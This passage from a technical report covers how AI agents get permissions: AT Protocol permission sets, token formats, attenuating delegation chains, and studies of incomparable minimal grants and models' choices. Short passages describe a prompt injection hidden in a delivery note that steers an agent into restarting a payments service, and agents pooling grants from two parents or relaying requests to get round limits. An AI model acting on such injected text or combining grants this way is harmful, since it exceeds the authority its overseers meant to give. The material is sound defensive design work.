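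Bluesky's `app.bsky.authCreatePosts` is a fairly small example. Mary's *feat*, a code change that adds a permission parser to an independent software library, gives the composite two entries. The first lets an app create posts and one related type of record, but not edit or delete them. The second lets it make two calls that handle video uploads. The broader `app.bsky.authFullApp` is for complete Bluesky apps and also covers settings and subscriptions.

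The rules for sets are strict, and most address a specific way a set could give an app more access than the user intended.

Bluesky's *0011 Auth Scopes for ATProto*, the proposal that introduced sets, warns that an unscrupulous developer can slip extra permissions into long lists that users have stopped reading closely. Sets address this by replacing part of the list with a title such as "Basic App Functionality", and the server should let users open the full list behind it. The owner of the namespace writes the title, so an app that uses someone else's set can't write its own flattering description of the access. However, a publisher could give a broad set a modest title, and users would have to open the list to find out.

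The namespace rule limits how much harm such a title could do. A set can only contain permissions for records and calls at its own level of the naming hierarchy or below. `app.example.feed.authOnlyPost` can include `app.example.feed.post` but not `app.example.actor.profile`, which is in a neighbouring branch. `app.example.authFull` is one level higher and can include both. Mary's parser enforces this by removing the last part of the set's name and checking that each permission begins with what remains. The rule stops a publisher from bundling access to other people's services into its own set, so a recipe site can't publish a set called "Save recipes" that also lets apps delete Bluesky posts.

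The rule is apparently easy to break by accident. The main sample set in AT Protocol's *Permissions* is named `com.example.authBasicFeatures`, but every permission in it begins with `app.example`, so a server that applied the rule would grant none of them.

A set can't use wildcards for record types or calls, so its publisher has to list each type by name. This prevents the silent growth that exclusions cause, because a new record type stays outside the set until someone adds it. The publisher can add types later, even while apps are using the set, so the rule is more effective against accidental growth than deliberate growth. An app can still request `repo:*`, which covers every record type, but only openly, as a separate permission, and the Bluesky proposal recommends warning the user.

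A set can still include some wildcards. It can let an app make one named call to any service, for example to send a moderation report to whichever moderation service the user has chosen. AT Protocol's newer developer guide also describes permissions for shared areas called spaces, and a set can cover every space of a given type that the user belongs to.

Three kinds of permission can't go into a set at all:

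- **Account:** reading or changing the email address, or replacing the user's entire collection of public records.
- **Identity:** changing the user's handle or the document that establishes who they are on the network.
- **Media:** uploading files.

An app has to request account and identity permissions separately, where the user can see and refuse them, because these permissions could allow a takeover. Someone who approves "Basic App Functionality" shouldn't also be letting an app change the name everyone knows them by. The ban on media uploads prevents a milder kind of overreach, in which an app gains the ability to store files in the user's account through a set about something else. The ban probably has more to do with the namespace rule, because a file type such as `image/*` belongs to no publisher. According to Bluesky's *@atproto/oauth-scopes*, the company's software enforced the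 ban only from version 0.3.0 of its permission library.

A set can't name a specific service as the destination for an app's calls. Instead, an entry can inherit its destination, or audience, from the app's request. If an app requests `include:app.example.authFull` with Example's chat service as the audience, the server passes that audience to each entry marked to inherit it. This is step 2 of the expansion, with services as the limit. The rule prevents a publisher from quietly directing the user's authenticated calls to a server of its choice. It also confines an app that asked for access to the chat service to that service, at least for the inheriting entries. An app that needs two services can request two sets, each with its own audience.

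If the request names no audience, the server should ignore entries that inherit their audience. When first added, Mary's parser instead replaced the missing audience with a wildcard, so an app that left out the limit got permission to make those calls to any service. A test in the same code change expects this result, so the error looks like a misreading of the rule rather than a coding slip. When a limit is missing, two careful programmers can write software that expands the same set differently.

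A server must ignore any entry that it doesn't fully understand. If a future version of AT Protocol added a field that limited an app to five posts a day, an older server that skipped only the unfamiliar field would let the app post without limit. Dropping the whole entry prevents this, and the server still grants the other entries, so the app can do most of its work. As a result, the same set can expand to fewer rights on an old server than on a new one. But if a server can't find a set's definition at the start of a session, the entire request fails.

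### Whether a set can include another set

AT Protocol sets apparently cannot include other sets, though the documentation doesn't explicitly rule this out. *Lexicon*, the specification for the files that define sets, lists record and call permissions as possible entries, and the newer guide adds spaces. Neither lists `include`, and servers must ignore entries of any unsupported type. The available code supports this reading, since *include-scope.d.ts*, part of Bluesky's own expansion software, recognises only record and call permissions inside a set, and Mary's parser rejects any other type as unknown.

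The resulting graph has only two layers of arrows, from the app's request to the sets and from each set to its permissions. Cycles can't occur, and a user who opens a set sees the permissions themselves. Apps compose permissions in the request, where they can combine several sets with individual permissions.

This design makes publishers repeat the same rights in several definitions. If the on-call company followed it, `respond` would have to list all six of its rights, `diagnose` four and `observe` two. To let its agents read a new kind of log, the company would have to edit all three definitions, and could easily forget one. With nesting, a single edit to `observe` changes all three composites, including `respond`, whose definition the engineer may not have looked at.

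## How a composite is carried in a credential and narrowed for another agent

When an administrator grants `respond` on 20 services, the on-call agent needs a credential to show to each of them. The company can put the name `respond` in the token and have each service look up the definition when a request arrives. Or it can expand the composite into its rights and put those in the token. Both tokens allow the same calls until somebody edits `respond`, which changes what the first token allows but not the second.

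### A name or an expanded list

The expanded grant has 120 pairs of right and service. Written out individually, with service names of about eight letters, they take up roughly 2,700 characters, compared with about 190 for the word `respond` and a list of the services. Listing the six rights once and the 20 services once would take under 300 characters, but this works only because every service gets the same rights. Size matters because tokens are usually sent in the headers of web requests, and servers limit header length.

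A composite's name is easier for people to read, but a service needs the definition to act on it. A token that lists the primitive rights instead needs no lookup. It is also better evidence, because an investigator who finds it in a log six months later can see what it allowed. If the token held only the name, the investigator would also need the definition that applied at the time.

Putting a composite's name in a token, rather than its list of rights, makes it easier to take a right away from everyone. Suppose the company finds passwords in its settings files and removes `config.read` from `diagnose`. Agents whose tokens carry the name lose the right as soon as the services see the new definition, while agents with expanded tokens keep it until the tokens expire. The drawback is that any right added to `diagnose` spreads just as quickly.

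| | Token carries the name | Token carries the expanded list |
|---|---|---|
| Length for `respond` on 20 services | About 190 characters | Up to about 2,700 characters |
| What a service needs to check a call | The token and the definition | The token |
| Somebody removes a right from `respond` | The agent loses it at the next lookup | The agent keeps it until the token expires |
| Somebody adds a right to `respond` | The agent gains it at the next lookup | The agent gains it only with a new token |

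Neither form makes it easy to cancel one agent's token early. For that, services have to check a list of cancelled tokens, or the company has to issue tokens that expire quickly.

A token can also carry neither a name nor a list. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, describes opaque tokens, which are random strings that a server looks up in a table. It recommends them for servers that handle many thousands of requests per second, because the lookup is fast. However, an agent must exchange its opaque token at a server to get a narrower one to pass on. Signed certificates are slower to check, but their holders can narrow them without contacting anyone.

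### AT Protocol's compromise

AT Protocol combines the two approaches, so a permission set behaves like an expanded list within a single access token but like a name across the whole session. Apps request permission sets by name. According to AT Protocol's *Permissions*, the rights behind an access token should stay fixed for the token's lifetime of 15 to 30 minutes. When the app refreshes its session and gets a new access token, the server may recompute the rights from the current version of the set.

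The server can keep a copy of the definition instead of fetching it at every refresh, but it should try to update that copy within 24 hours. If a publisher removes a right from a set, an app could therefore keep that right for about 24 and a half hours, because the server could issue a token from the old copy just before updating it, and that token would last another half hour.

An app could also keep a removed right for much longer if the server can't fetch the new definition, because the server may go on using the old one. The recommended limit on using the old definition is 90 days for new sessions, and existing sessions should continue even after that. A publisher that removes a dangerous right therefore has no firm deadline by which every app will have lost it. An earlier proposal would have let publishers clear the saved copies, but AT Protocol has not adopted it.

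The designers wanted apps to gain new features without making users log in again. If a publisher invents a record type for polls, it can add that type to its set, and apps that users have already approved can start creating polls after a refresh. The session is still limited to the scopes the user approved at the start, but one of those scopes names a set, so the app's permissions can grow when the publisher adds to that set.

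The drawback is that apps can receive rights the user never saw listed. Even a user who read the full list behind "Basic App Functionality" would not have seen polls there. The namespace rule and the ban on account and identity permissions limit the damage. AT Protocol also suggests, but does not require, that servers use a shared lookup service that monitors sets for hostile changes.

The namespace rule would give little protection to the on-call company, where all the rights belong to one publisher. If an engineer added `secrets.read` to `diagnose`, every running agent with `diagnose` or `respond` would receive it at the next refresh. The company could avoid this by limiting each refreshed grant to the rights that the administrator originally approved. Removals would still take effect automatically, but additions would need new approval. This loses the convenience of automatic additions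 that AT Protocol's designers wanted, but that seems reasonable for agents that can restart the payments service.

### The subset condition

The same choice between names and lists comes up when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the on-call agent starts a helper to investigate the checkout slowdown. If it gave the helper its own token, the helper could restart payments. Instead it can attenuate the grant, which means passing it on with rights removed or limits tightened, never widened:

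| | On-call agent | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | `respond` | `diagnose` |
| Services | All 20 | Checkout |
| Pairs of right and service | 120 | 4 |
| Expires | 23:00 | 21:30 |

Let $P$ be the parent's grant and $C$ the child's, with both expanded into primitive rights. The handover is valid if it meets three conditions:

1. Every pair of right and service in $C$ is also in $P$, so $E(C) \subseteq E(P)$.
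2. For each of those pairs, $P$'s limits allow every call that $C$'s limits allow.
3. $C$ expires no later than $P$.

The helper's grant passes, since its four pairs are among the parent's 120 and it expires an hour and a half earlier. The on-call agent could also drop `config.read` and delegate only the three rights that the investigation needs. It doesn't need a composite with exactly those three rights, because the conditions apply to the expanded rights.

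Before comparing a helper's grant with its parent's, the software has to expand both from the same version of the definitions, and the helper's token should carry the expanded list. Comparing only the names would wrongly reject the helper's grant, because `diagnose` and `respond` are different strings. It would also wrongly accept a helper with `diagnose` on all 20 services from a parent with `diagnose` on checkout alone, because the names match. Comparing the services too would fix the second mistake, but it wouldn't account for changes to the definitions. Suppose the parent's token carries an expanded list from Monday, the helper's token carries the name `diagnose`, and on Tuesday an engineer adds `secrets.read` to the definition. The helper now has a right that its parent lacks.

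The condition on limits is harder to check, because a limit can cover infinitely many values. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) sets out rules for each type of limit. It is an individual proposal to the IETF, still in progress and not endorsed by the IETF. Version 01 is dated 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December. Under its rules, a child's numerical range must lie within the parent's, and a child's list of allowed values must be a subset of the parent's. A child's list of excluded values must instead contain everything on the parent's list. In an example from the first version, published in March, a parent excludes "a" and "b" while the child excludes only "a", which would let the child use a value the parent can't.

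Free-form conditions are riskier. The March version allowed conditions in a small expression language where "and" (`&&`) binds more tightly than "or" (`||`). Suppose the parent's condition is `service == "checkout"`, and the child's is `service == "checkout" && lines < 100 || true`. The child's condition repeats the parent's and appears to add a restriction, but it is true for every service. The March version therefore required brackets around each added clause. The June version removes these expressions and text patterns from the core format and leaves them to extensions. Each extension must define a comparison that never accepts a wider limit, even if it sometimes rejects a narrower one.

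Adding a limit can also make a handover invalid. In Niyikiza's format, if a token limits any argument of a tool, the tool accepts only the arguments that the token lists. Suppose the parent may read logs with `service` limited to 20 names. If it adds a limit of 100 on `lines` for the helper, the handover fails because the parent may not use `lines` at all. The issuer can avoid this by listing `lines` in the original token with any value allowed.

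The format can't represent composites. Services must compare tool names as exact strings and may not treat one name as an alias for others, so they can't treat `respond` as including `diagnose`. The company would have to expand `respond` into individual tools before issuing the on-call agent's token. That token would still be fairly short, with six tools that each accept any of 20 services. The helper's token would have four tools that accept only checkout.

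### From macaroons to signed chains

A service also needs a way to confirm that the handover obeyed these conditions. The existing OAuth method is token exchange, in which an agent asks the authorisation server for a narrower token. Niyikiza points out that the agents then depend on that server at every handover.

Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, removed this dependence and are the model for most of the later designs. The idea that a holder can weaken a permission but not strengthen it is older and comes from operating-system research. A macaroon turns it into a practical credential. The issuer computes a keyed checksum (an HMAC) of the token's identifier, using a secret key $K$. A holder that wants to add a restriction, called a caveat, computes a new checksum of the caveat, using the old checksum as the key:

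$$t_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier}), \qquad t_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(t_{i-1}, \text{caveat}_i)$$

The holder passes on only the caveats and the latest checksum. The recipient can add another caveat but can't remove one, because removing it would require the earlier checksum. The service knows $K$, so it can recompute the whole sequence and compare the final checksum with the one it received.

Every service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key, so any of them could also forge one, as Prakash (2026) notes in *AIP*. If all 20 services in the on-call company shared one key, an attacker who took over the search service could issue tokens to restart the payments service.

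Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) therefore uses public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the key's owner can make. A token starts with a block signed by the person or system that grants the authority. Each agent that delegates adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the recipient, narrows the rights and gives a reason for the handover. The last agent can add a block that reports the outcome. Prakash gives this example:

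| Block | Signed by | Rights | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The original issuer | All tools | Up to $5.00 |
| 1 | Orchestrator | Search and browse | Up to $0.50 |
| 2 | Research agent | Search | Up to $0.10 |
| 3 | Temporary agent | None (reports the result) | $0.03 spent |

A service checks every signature and evaluates the rules in all the blocks, so a block that would widen the grant fails. The spending limits are weaker than they look, because each applies to one token and the service doesn't add them up. The orchestrator could give 20 helpers $0.50 each, and all 20 tokens would pass although together they allow $10. Prakash leaves tracking total spending to the software that runs the agents.

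The chains are small and quick to check. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. A token with five delegations is under 2.5 KB and takes less than a millisecond to verify. In a test with a real language model, the protocol accounted for about 2.4 milliseconds of a 2.7-second task. Prakash ran all the tests on one computer, so the timings don't include network delays.

AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's security tests, while an ordinary signed token stopped 400. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary token, because the 200 attacks it missed broke two rules that such tokens don't have, a limit on the number of delegations and a ban on leaving the reason blank. A dishonest agent could pass the second check by writing a false reason. The tests are better evidence on whether an agent can widen a grant, since none of the 100 attempts succeeded.

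Niyikiza's design is similar, but it also protects against copied tokens. Each token contains its holder's public key, and the holder signs every call, including the tool and its arguments. AIP tokens lack this protection, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires. Niyikiza's tokens also contain a fingerprint of their parent token, which stops a holder from presenting a grant for one task as part of another.

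Macaroons have one advantage over this design. In June 2026, Neil Madden pointed out on the IETF's OAuth mailing list that adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the old checksum, whereas in the new draft the parent token remains valid. He asked what would stop a helper from reusing its parent's token. Niki Aimable Niyikiza replied that the helper would need the parent's private key, and that parent tokens stay valid so that an orchestrator can start several helpers and keep working itself. However, anyone who steals the orchestrator's key gets all of its authority until the token expires.

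### The intersection along a chain

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a general rule for chains of any length. Each link records the set of rights $K_i$ that its holder had at the time. The agent at the end can use only the rights that appear in every set and have not expired:

$$K^* = \bigcap_{i=0}^{n} K_i$$

If every handover met the subset condition, this intersection is the last agent's set, which for the checkout helper is four pairs. The rule matters when an earlier handover broke that condition. For example, if faulty software gave the helper `shell.exec` on checkout, the intersection would leave that right out because the on-call agent never held it. In Tallam's design the software should already have refused the handover, so the intersection is a second check.

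Each link records the rights held at the time, so the chain has the same weakness as an expanded list. If an administrator takes `config.read` away from the on-call agent at 9:00, a helper that received it at 8:50 keeps it. Tallam defends this, arguing that a delegation should depend on what the delegator could legitimately pass on when delegating. The design requires every right to have an end date, so the helper eventually loses it. AIP and Niyikiza's draft also rely mainly on expiry, and Prakash recommends token lifetimes of under an hour.

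None of this has a complete mathematical proof yet. Tallam argues informally for the main properties, and Niyikiza reports that formal verification of the rules for comparing limits is in progress.

### Where attenuation fails

An agent can still become a confused deputy when its credential is attenuated, although Tallam claims that attenuation rules this out because an agent can't exceed the authority of its chain. In the delivery-note attack, the on-call agent legitimately holds `service.restart` on payments, so the chain is valid and the restart goes ahead. Niyikiza acknowledges that an attacker can still steer an agent among the resources its token covers. Bucci and colleagues suggest that an agent with rights on many resources should first delegate to itself a grant for the one it is about to use. This helps if ordinary software chooses the service from the engineer's request, but if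 the misled model chooses it, the agent will make itself a valid token for payments.

Another gap appears when a helper has two parents. Suppose the on-call agent gives the helper `diagnose` on checkout but withholds `status.post`. A second agent, which keeps customers informed, gives the same helper `status.post` on checkout so that it can announce progress. Both handovers meet the subset condition, but the helper now holds all five rights from the two grants. It can read a password in checkout's settings and publish it on the status page, which neither parent meant to allow.

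The intersection rule doesn't prevent this, because it applies along one chain and the helper has two. Intersecting the two grants would leave the helper with no rights. Niyikiza's services check each call against a single chain, so the helper can't combine its tokens in one call, but it can read the settings with one token and then post with the other.

Bucci and colleagues think delegation should support combining grants from different sources, since people do it all the time. They describe a restriction called continuity, which limits a task to the set of permissions fixed at its start. This would stop the helper from mixing the two grants by accident. They would still let people combine permissions on purpose, and they warn that agents can get around such restrictions by sharing credentials or relaying requests for each other.

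Overly strict limits on further delegation can lead agents to share more access than necessary. AIP allows three delegations by default, and issuers in Niyikiza's scheme also set a maximum. Bucci and colleagues call banning delegation an "anti-pattern". An agent that can't give a helper a narrow grant may share its own key, which gives the helper all of the key's permissions. Niyikiza warns that setting the maximum too low encourages agents to reuse broader tokens.

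A narrow grant doesn't limit what agents tell each other. An on-call agent that has read the payments password could include it in the helper's instructions, and the helper could then log in to the payments database even though it has rights only on checkout.

Messages from the helper back to the on-call agent can be just as harmful. Suppose the helper reads the malicious delivery note in checkout's logs and reports that payments needs an immediate restart. The helper can't restart anything, but the on-call agent can, and it has little reason to distrust the helper. If it follows the advice, the customer gets the restart without the helper exceeding its grant. The payments service would record a valid request from the on-call agent, with no sign of the helper or the customer.

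## What the smallest sufficient set of permissions means

For the checkout investigation, the on-call agent can grant its helper four right-service pairs, or three if it drops `config.read`. The three-pair grant is clearly better because it is a subset of the four and still covers the work. Least privilege is easy to apply when the possible grants nest like this, but when they don't, there can be several smallest grants.

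A task here is the set $T$ of operations that an agent has to perform, and the footprint $A(F)$ of a grant $F$ is the set of operations it allows. The grant is sufficient if its footprint covers the task:

$$T \subseteq A(F)$$

A sufficient grant $F$ is minimal if no sufficient grant $G$ has a strictly smaller footprint, meaning $A(G) \subsetneq A(F)$. Because the comparison is by set inclusion, a grant with six operations is smaller than one with 80 only if all six are among the 80.

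### From separate rights to bundles

If the company can grant each pair of right and service separately, every task has exactly one smallest footprint, which is $T$ itself. The administrator can grant exactly the pairs in $T$, and any other sufficient footprint must contain all of $T$ plus at least one more pair. For the checkout investigation, the smallest footprint is the three pairs without `config.read`.

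Bundling removes this guarantee, although it doesn't always cause a conflict. Suppose the company offers only its three composites on checkout. `observe` isn't sufficient, and `respond` includes every right in `diagnose`, so `diagnose` is still the unique minimum, even though it has a surplus right.

Now suppose the company offers only two ready-made grants, `diagnose` on all 20 services and `respond` on checkout alone. Both are sufficient. The first has 80 pairs, 76 of them on services other than checkout, and none allows changes. The second has six pairs. Four are also in the first grant, and the other two are the rights to restart checkout and post on its public status page. Neither grant contains the other, so they are incomparable and both are minimal.

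They also expose the company to different attacks, and the definition of least privilege doesn't determine which is worse. An attacker who misleads an agent with the first grant might get it to read the payments database password in that service's settings. With the second grant, the attacker could take checkout down.

### Minimal grants in Microsoft's and Google's tables

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measured how often this happens in two published permission catalogues. The first is for Microsoft Graph, the interface apps use to reach mail, files, calendars and user directories in Microsoft's cloud. It links 919 permissions to the endpoints they open, where an endpoint is roughly one operation an app can request. The second is Google's, which covers 23,852 methods, Google's term for operations, across 517 programming interfaces. It lists the OAuth scopes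 that authorise each method, and an app needs only one of them. Nearly half the methods list more than one scope, and one lists 73.

Xu computed every footprint from these tables and generated tasks from their structure. One Google task, for example, consists of all the methods for one type of resource, if there are two to 25 of them. A Graph task is a group of two to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts.

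To find the minimal grants, Xu used hitting sets. Each operation in a task has a list of permissions that allow it, and a sufficient grant needs at least one permission from every list. A set that achieves this is a hitting set, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some list without a match. The checkout investigation makes a small example, if the company offers its three composites and `watch-release` = {`deployments.read`, `metrics.stream`}, all on checkout:

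| Operation | Composites that allow it |
|---|---|
| Read logs | `observe`, `diagnose`, `respond` |
| Stream metrics | `observe`, `watch-release`, `diagnose`, `respond` |
| Read deployment history | `watch-release`, `diagnose`, `respond` |

There are three minimal hitting sets: `diagnose` alone, with a footprint of four rights; `respond` alone, with six; and `observe` and `watch-release` together, with three. The next step discards any footprint that contains another, which leaves only `observe` with `watch-release`. This grant includes the most permissions but allows exactly what the task needs. Limiting the search to minimal sets can't rule out a smaller footprint, because removing a redundant permission never makes a footprint larger.

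For many of the Graph tasks, more than one grant survived the comparison:

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Share with no unique minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, app acting for a user at work | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, app acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, app acting for a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods for one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random groups of two, three or five methods | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

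The figure for personal accounts is rough because it rests on only 24 tasks. Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes for individual services. The same conflict recurs across related tasks. The 90 affected resource tasks at Google involve only 24 distinct sets of competing grants, so a few new scopes could resolve many of them.

One Google example concerns BigQuery, a data-analysis service. According to Xu, an app that reads information about BigQuery projects has two minimal grants:

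| Scope | Methods allowed | Methods that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The first gives access to less, but the second allows fewer changes. Aות count of 61 changes is odd for a scope called read-only, but it may include some reads because Xu infers changes mainly from the type of web request.

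The example may also depend on which of Google's lists one uses. Google Cloud's reference pages for listing BigQuery projects and for looking up a project's service account both list a third accepted scope, `bigquery.readonly`. If that scope allows only part of what `bigquery` allows, as its name suggests, `bigquery` isn't minimal for these two methods. The machine-readable table may omit the scope. This would undermine the example more than the overall rates, but it shows how much a minimum depends on a complete list of alternatives.

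### Levels and risk measures

A numerical score may break only some of these ties. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a `privilegeLevel` from 1 to 4. When Xu scored each grant by its highest-level permission, 67.4% of competing pairs tied for apps acting for a user at work, and 74.4% for apps acting on their own.

The level isn't much better at ranking nested grants, since it also tied about 61% of pairs in which one sufficient grant contained the other. When Xu counted each distinct pair once, the tie rates were 61.9% for competing pairs and 62.5% for nested pairs in the first mode, and 67.7% and 64.5% in the second. The scale is therefore about equally coarse for both kinds of pair.

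Google publishes no such levels, so Xu reconstructed a five-level scale from *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark designed to give each task a unique minimum. Three versions of this scale ranked the two members equally in 90.7% to 98.7% of competing Google pairs. The version based only on the type of web request produced ties in 92.0% of Google pairs and in 89.0% to 92.0% of pairs in the two main Graph modes, so most of the apparent difference between the catalogues comes from the choice of scale.

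Even when one score ranks one grant as smaller than another, a different reasonable score may reverse the order. Xu compared grants by four measures: the number of operations, the number of operations that change something, the number of services reached, and whether the grant reaches any administrative functions. At least two measures gave opposite rankings for 28.7% of the 150 competing Google pairs. The figures for the two main Graph modes were 23.4% and 15.7%. For example, an app can manage application registrations with either one permission that reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change something, or a pair of permissions that reaches 297, only 20 of which change anything.

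The four measures don't conflict for most competing pairs, so the lack of a unique minimum is often less of a problem than it might seem. Some apparent conflicts are also easy to settle. For example, an app can list Google Analytics accounts with either `analytics.readonly`, which covers 73 methods across three services, or `analytics.edit`, which covers 148 methods across two. Neither scope contains the other, but few reviewers would choose the editing scope just to reach one fewer service.

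A very broad permission can also count as minimal. To list and create permission grants on Graph, an app acting on its own can use `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Both are level 4, and both are minimal because at least one of the 11 endpoints lies outside the 355. Both also let the app create further permission grants, and the endpoint counts don't include what those grants allow.

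The gap between the broadest and narrowest minimal grants was usually smaller than that. The median ratio was 2.0 on Google and 3.6 and 3.1 in the main Graph modes. The ratio exceeded ten in 16.7% of the distinct conflicts among Google's resource tasks and 27.5% of those for Graph apps acting for a user at work. In one extreme case, an app can edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel with a grant that reaches six operations or one that reaches 265.

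### What makes minimal grants compete

Xu sorted the competing pairs into three classes. In the first, one grant reaches more operations while the other can change more. This class includes the on-call company's two ready-made grants but is the rarest, with 5.2% to 12.7% of pairs on Google and in the two main Graph modes. In the second class, with 27.8% to 46.0%, each grant reaches a service that the other doesn't. The remaining 41.3% to 66.9% differ in how finely the vendor has divided its permissions. Typically a broad permission over a central area competes with a narrow one over a specialised area, as in the directory example. This third class contains every pair left over from the first two tests, so its size depends partly on the order of the tests.

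In principle, the vendor can always remove such a conflict by adding a permission for just the overlap between the two grants. It would be smaller than either grant and still cover the task, since both grants do. In the on-call company, the overlap is `diagnose` on checkout. The company could add that grant in a minute, whereas a vendor has to maintain each new permission and explain it to customers. Xu expects vendors to find adding a permission most practical for the third class, where it fits into an existing area. A permission for the second class would have to span services that the catalogue deliberately keeps apart.

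### Acquiring rights one step at a time

An agent can start with few scopes and request more as needed, as the guidance for the Model Context Protocol recommends. But if it picks the smallest grant for each call, it could end up with far more permissions than a single grant chosen for the whole job would include.

Xu tested this on 23,448 generated workflows of two to eight Google methods. A program that always took the narrowest minimal grant for the next step ended with a minimal grant for the whole workflow 98.8% to 99.5% of the time. Even a program that always took the widest minimal grant exceeded the whole-workflow minimum in only 5.5% of cases. On Google, the choice of grant at each step matters more than the accumulation of grants across steps.

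Google is a favourable case, though, because its scopes mostly nest. Competing minima occur at about ten times the rate in Graph, and Xu couldn't run the test on Graph because its table lacks the necessary structure. Each workflow also used only one Google interface, while an agent might read a spreadsheet, search a mailbox and create a calendar entry in a single job.

### Which minimal grant the models choose

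If the tables allow several minimal grants, the model's choice determines how much authority the agent receives. Xu tested six leading language models from six companies. In the first experiment, each model saw a task and every minimal grant for it, and chose one grant. The models made 1,176 choices over 98 sets of competing grants. For half of the choices, they saw only the permission names, and for the other half they also saw the number of operations.

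When shown only the grants' names, the models chose the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. All six agreed on 39.8% of the sets. When the number of operations was also shown, they chose the grant with the fewest 79.9% of the time. Three models did so almost every time, while the other three did so in 53.1% to 76.5% of cases. Some models apparently considered something other than the count, which could be sensible if the grant with fewer operations lets an agent change more.

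The second experiment mixed minimal grants with strictly larger ones for 285 Graph tasks and told the models to choose the option with the least additional authority. The results over 1,708 choices depend heavily on the standard:

| Standard | Share of choices that met it |
|---|---|
| The grant is minimal | 99.0% |
| No option allows fewer operations | 74.1% |
| No option scores lower on any of the four measures | 66.7% |

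These models would score almost perfectly on a test of minimality alone, but in 22.1% of choices, another option was at least as small on every measure and smaller on at least one. No weighting of the four measures would justify those choices, unless the reviewer cared about differences between particular operations that the counts don't capture.

The 99% figure may overstate the models' ability. When a task had too few larger grants, Xu made one by adding a permission to a minimal grant. A model could reject such an option just by comparing the lists, since it contained every permission in a shorter option plus one more. The models also chose from prepared options, whereas a deployed agent has to write its own request, which may include too few permissions or name a scope that doesn't exist.

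### From generated tasks to real work

The main limit of Xu's study is that software generated the tasks from the catalogues. The 29.8% to 33.3% for Graph is a share of endpoint groups, so it does not measure how often deployed agents meet competing minima. The problem could be rare if agents mostly perform a few common jobs with unique minima, or routine if their common jobs include the directory tasks. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to practice by studying the permissions that real Microsoft 365 apps request. It found that excessive access was common, but over-requesting is a different problem from choosing between two minimal grants.

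The tables also leave out restrictions on particular resources. According to Microsoft's overview of Graph permissions, some access also requires a separate role, so an app may be able to do less than its footprint suggests. Xu argues that finer detail could only make more permissions incomparable, which is right if the available grants stay the same. But an administrator who can set such restrictions can also create smaller grants, as the on-call company does when it limits `diagnose` to checkout.

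Another kind of conflict doesn't appear in the tables because Xu fixes the operations in advance, while an agent can often choose among plans. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that one valid plan may need a local secret while another needs a remote service, even when every right is available separately. For example, the on-call agent might explain the slowdown from checkout's metrics, logs and deployment history, or it might compare the metrics with recent changes in the settings, which takes `metrics.stream` and `config.read`. Each plan has a unique smallest set of permissions, but neither set contains the other.

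Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, recommend comparing plans before tailoring permissions to one of them. They would first look for an adequate plan that works within the permissions the agent already has. If the drawbacks of the remaining plans can't be ranked against each other, they would present all of those plans with their trade-offs.

### What a reviewer should see

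A company could avoid asking a person by assigning weights in advance. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. If the on-call company applied these weights to each pair and counted restarts and public posts as writing, `diagnose` on all 20 services would score 80 and `respond` on checkout would score 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. `respond` would have the higher score only if the weight for writing were above 38. A company that loses a lot of money when checkout stops might well set it that high. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that administrators define these scores and that they are not an objective measure of privilege.

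Whoever approves the grant should therefore see the alternatives that the software would otherwise choose between silently, as Xu recommends. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that could do part of this work. It compares two sets of access rules written in the Cedar language and reports, for each action, whether the new set is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. It considers every possible request, so it can catch differences that a few test cases would miss. "Incomparable" by itself doesn't help a reviewer much, however. The useful information is what each grant allows that the other doesn't:

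| | `diagnose` on all 20 services | `respond` on checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of right and service | 80 | 6 |
| Pairs the task doesn't need | 77 | 3 |
| Services reached | 20 | 1 |
| Allowed only by this grant | Reading the logs, metrics, deployment history and settings of 19 other services | Restarting checkout and posting to its public status page |

The last row should be the most prominent, because the counts give a database password the same weight as a routine performance figure. For the same reason, the software should list options that are worse on every count last rather than hide them.

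The reviewer should also consider the overlap, `diagnose` on checkout, which the company could create as a separate grant. It contains four pairs, allows no changes and covers one service. If the company can create it before the investigation has to start, the reviewer doesn't need to choose between the other two grants.

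## Deriving an agent's permissions from its task

The examples so far have assumed that somebody already knows which operations a task needs. But on the night of the slowdown, an engineer tells the on-call agent only to "find out why checkout is slow." A person or program has to turn that instruction into a grant before the agent can read any logs.

Researchers have tried four main ways of doing this automatically:

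| Approach | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | The agent's planned calls and the service's list of scopes | The cheapest scopes that cover the plan |
| Learned roles | Test runs with some tools removed | A few reusable roles, one of which goes to each new task |
| Prediction | The task text and the requester's department | A set of permissions for that task |
| Generated rules | The task text and the available tools | Rules on tools and their arguments for that task |

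### Solving for the cheapest scopes

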